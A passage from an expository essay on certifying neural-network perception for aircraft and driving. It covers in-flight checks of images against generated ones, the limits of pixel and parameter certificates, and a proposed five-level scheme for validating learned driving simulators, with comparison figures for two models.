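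A program could check this in flight by searching for a θ whose generated image lies within ε of what the camera recorded, much as Stutz's group searched for the closest letter. If it finds one and the margin condition holds, the certificate applies to that image. Otherwise, the aircraft shouldn't rely on the network. Glare or an adversarial patch would usually cause the program to reject the image, and a poor search would cause unnecessary rejections rather than false assurance. Given the errors in the table above, though, an ε small enough to certify would probably make the program reject most real images.

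*Position* also objects that users can't interpret the size of a pixel certificate. A ball of radius 2 may contain every other image in a dataset or none of them. Ranges in metres and degrees avoid this problem, as they did for TaxiNet, but a radius in latent space doesn't. The paper also warns that pixel certificates usually don't cover geometric attacks, which is a reason to want parameter certificates as well.

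Certificates may also help attackers. Someone who can see which inputs are certified knows where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Secrecy would help less with only one or two parameters, because an attacker with access to the network can find the weak values by searching.

The best general reply to the paper's argument is that a partial guarantee still improves security, a point raised in its own section on alternative views. Cullen and colleagues accept this but expect people to misread such guarantees, a prediction the paper doesn't test. Publishing each certificate with its parameter range, its generator and a list of known exclusions would address the misreading. The paper's call for shared, carefully audited code has better support, because researchers found errors in the programs for smoothed rotation and for homographies.

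### Who tests the simulator?

If a learned generator supplies the images, someone has to test the generator before a proof about those images can count as evidence. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) make this argument about world models that generate driving videos in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. Engineers normally trust the simulator and test the driving software, but when the simulator is learned, both are in doubt.

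Such models are trained mostly on videos of people driving sensibly, which contain few examples of what happens after a strange manoeuvre. Software under test may make such a manoeuvre, and the model then has little data from which to predict the result.

The paper proposes five levels of evidence:

- L0: the video looks realistic.
- L1: the simulated world responds to the driver's actions.
- L2: the developers state the conditions and length of time for which the responses are valid, and the simulator detects and refuses anything outside them.
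- L3: engineers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure.
- L4: within the stated conditions, results in simulation predict results on the road.

To test the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues compared two open models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, on 400 driving clips. Vista's videos scored better on the standard measure of visual quality, with 151.3 to Epona's 159.4 (lower is better). But when told to perform one of eight manoeuvres, Vista performed the right one 33% of the time and Epona 54%, with 12.5% expected by chance. Vista's path was off by an average of 4.56 metres and Epona's by 2.35. The average error stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that the better-looking simulator may be the less reliable one.

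Most of the generators in verified control loops avoid this problem. In the taxiing and braking studies, equations of motion determined where the vehicle went, and the network only rendered the view from that position. Engineers therefore need to validate only that the picture is right for a given state. Oefinger and colleagues exempt reconstructed scenes from their strongest criticism, because engineers can partly measure a reconstruction's errors against the original recording. They present their five levels as an initial proposal and haven't shown that the levels are sufficient together.

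This reply doesn't answer the core of the objection. The reported errors show that the picture for a given state is often wrong. The highest level would require tests like the one on the California track, where the simulated results usually matched the real ones. Such a correlation is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out individual exceptions.

Testing coverage directly also gives only a statistical guarantee for real images, even if the verifier has proved the margin with certainty. Suppose an engineer takes 3,000 photographs at random from the intended conditions and finds that every one lies within ε of a generated image. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 random angles, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of such photographs lie further than ε from every generated image. This limit doesn't hold against an attacker who chooses the conditions either.
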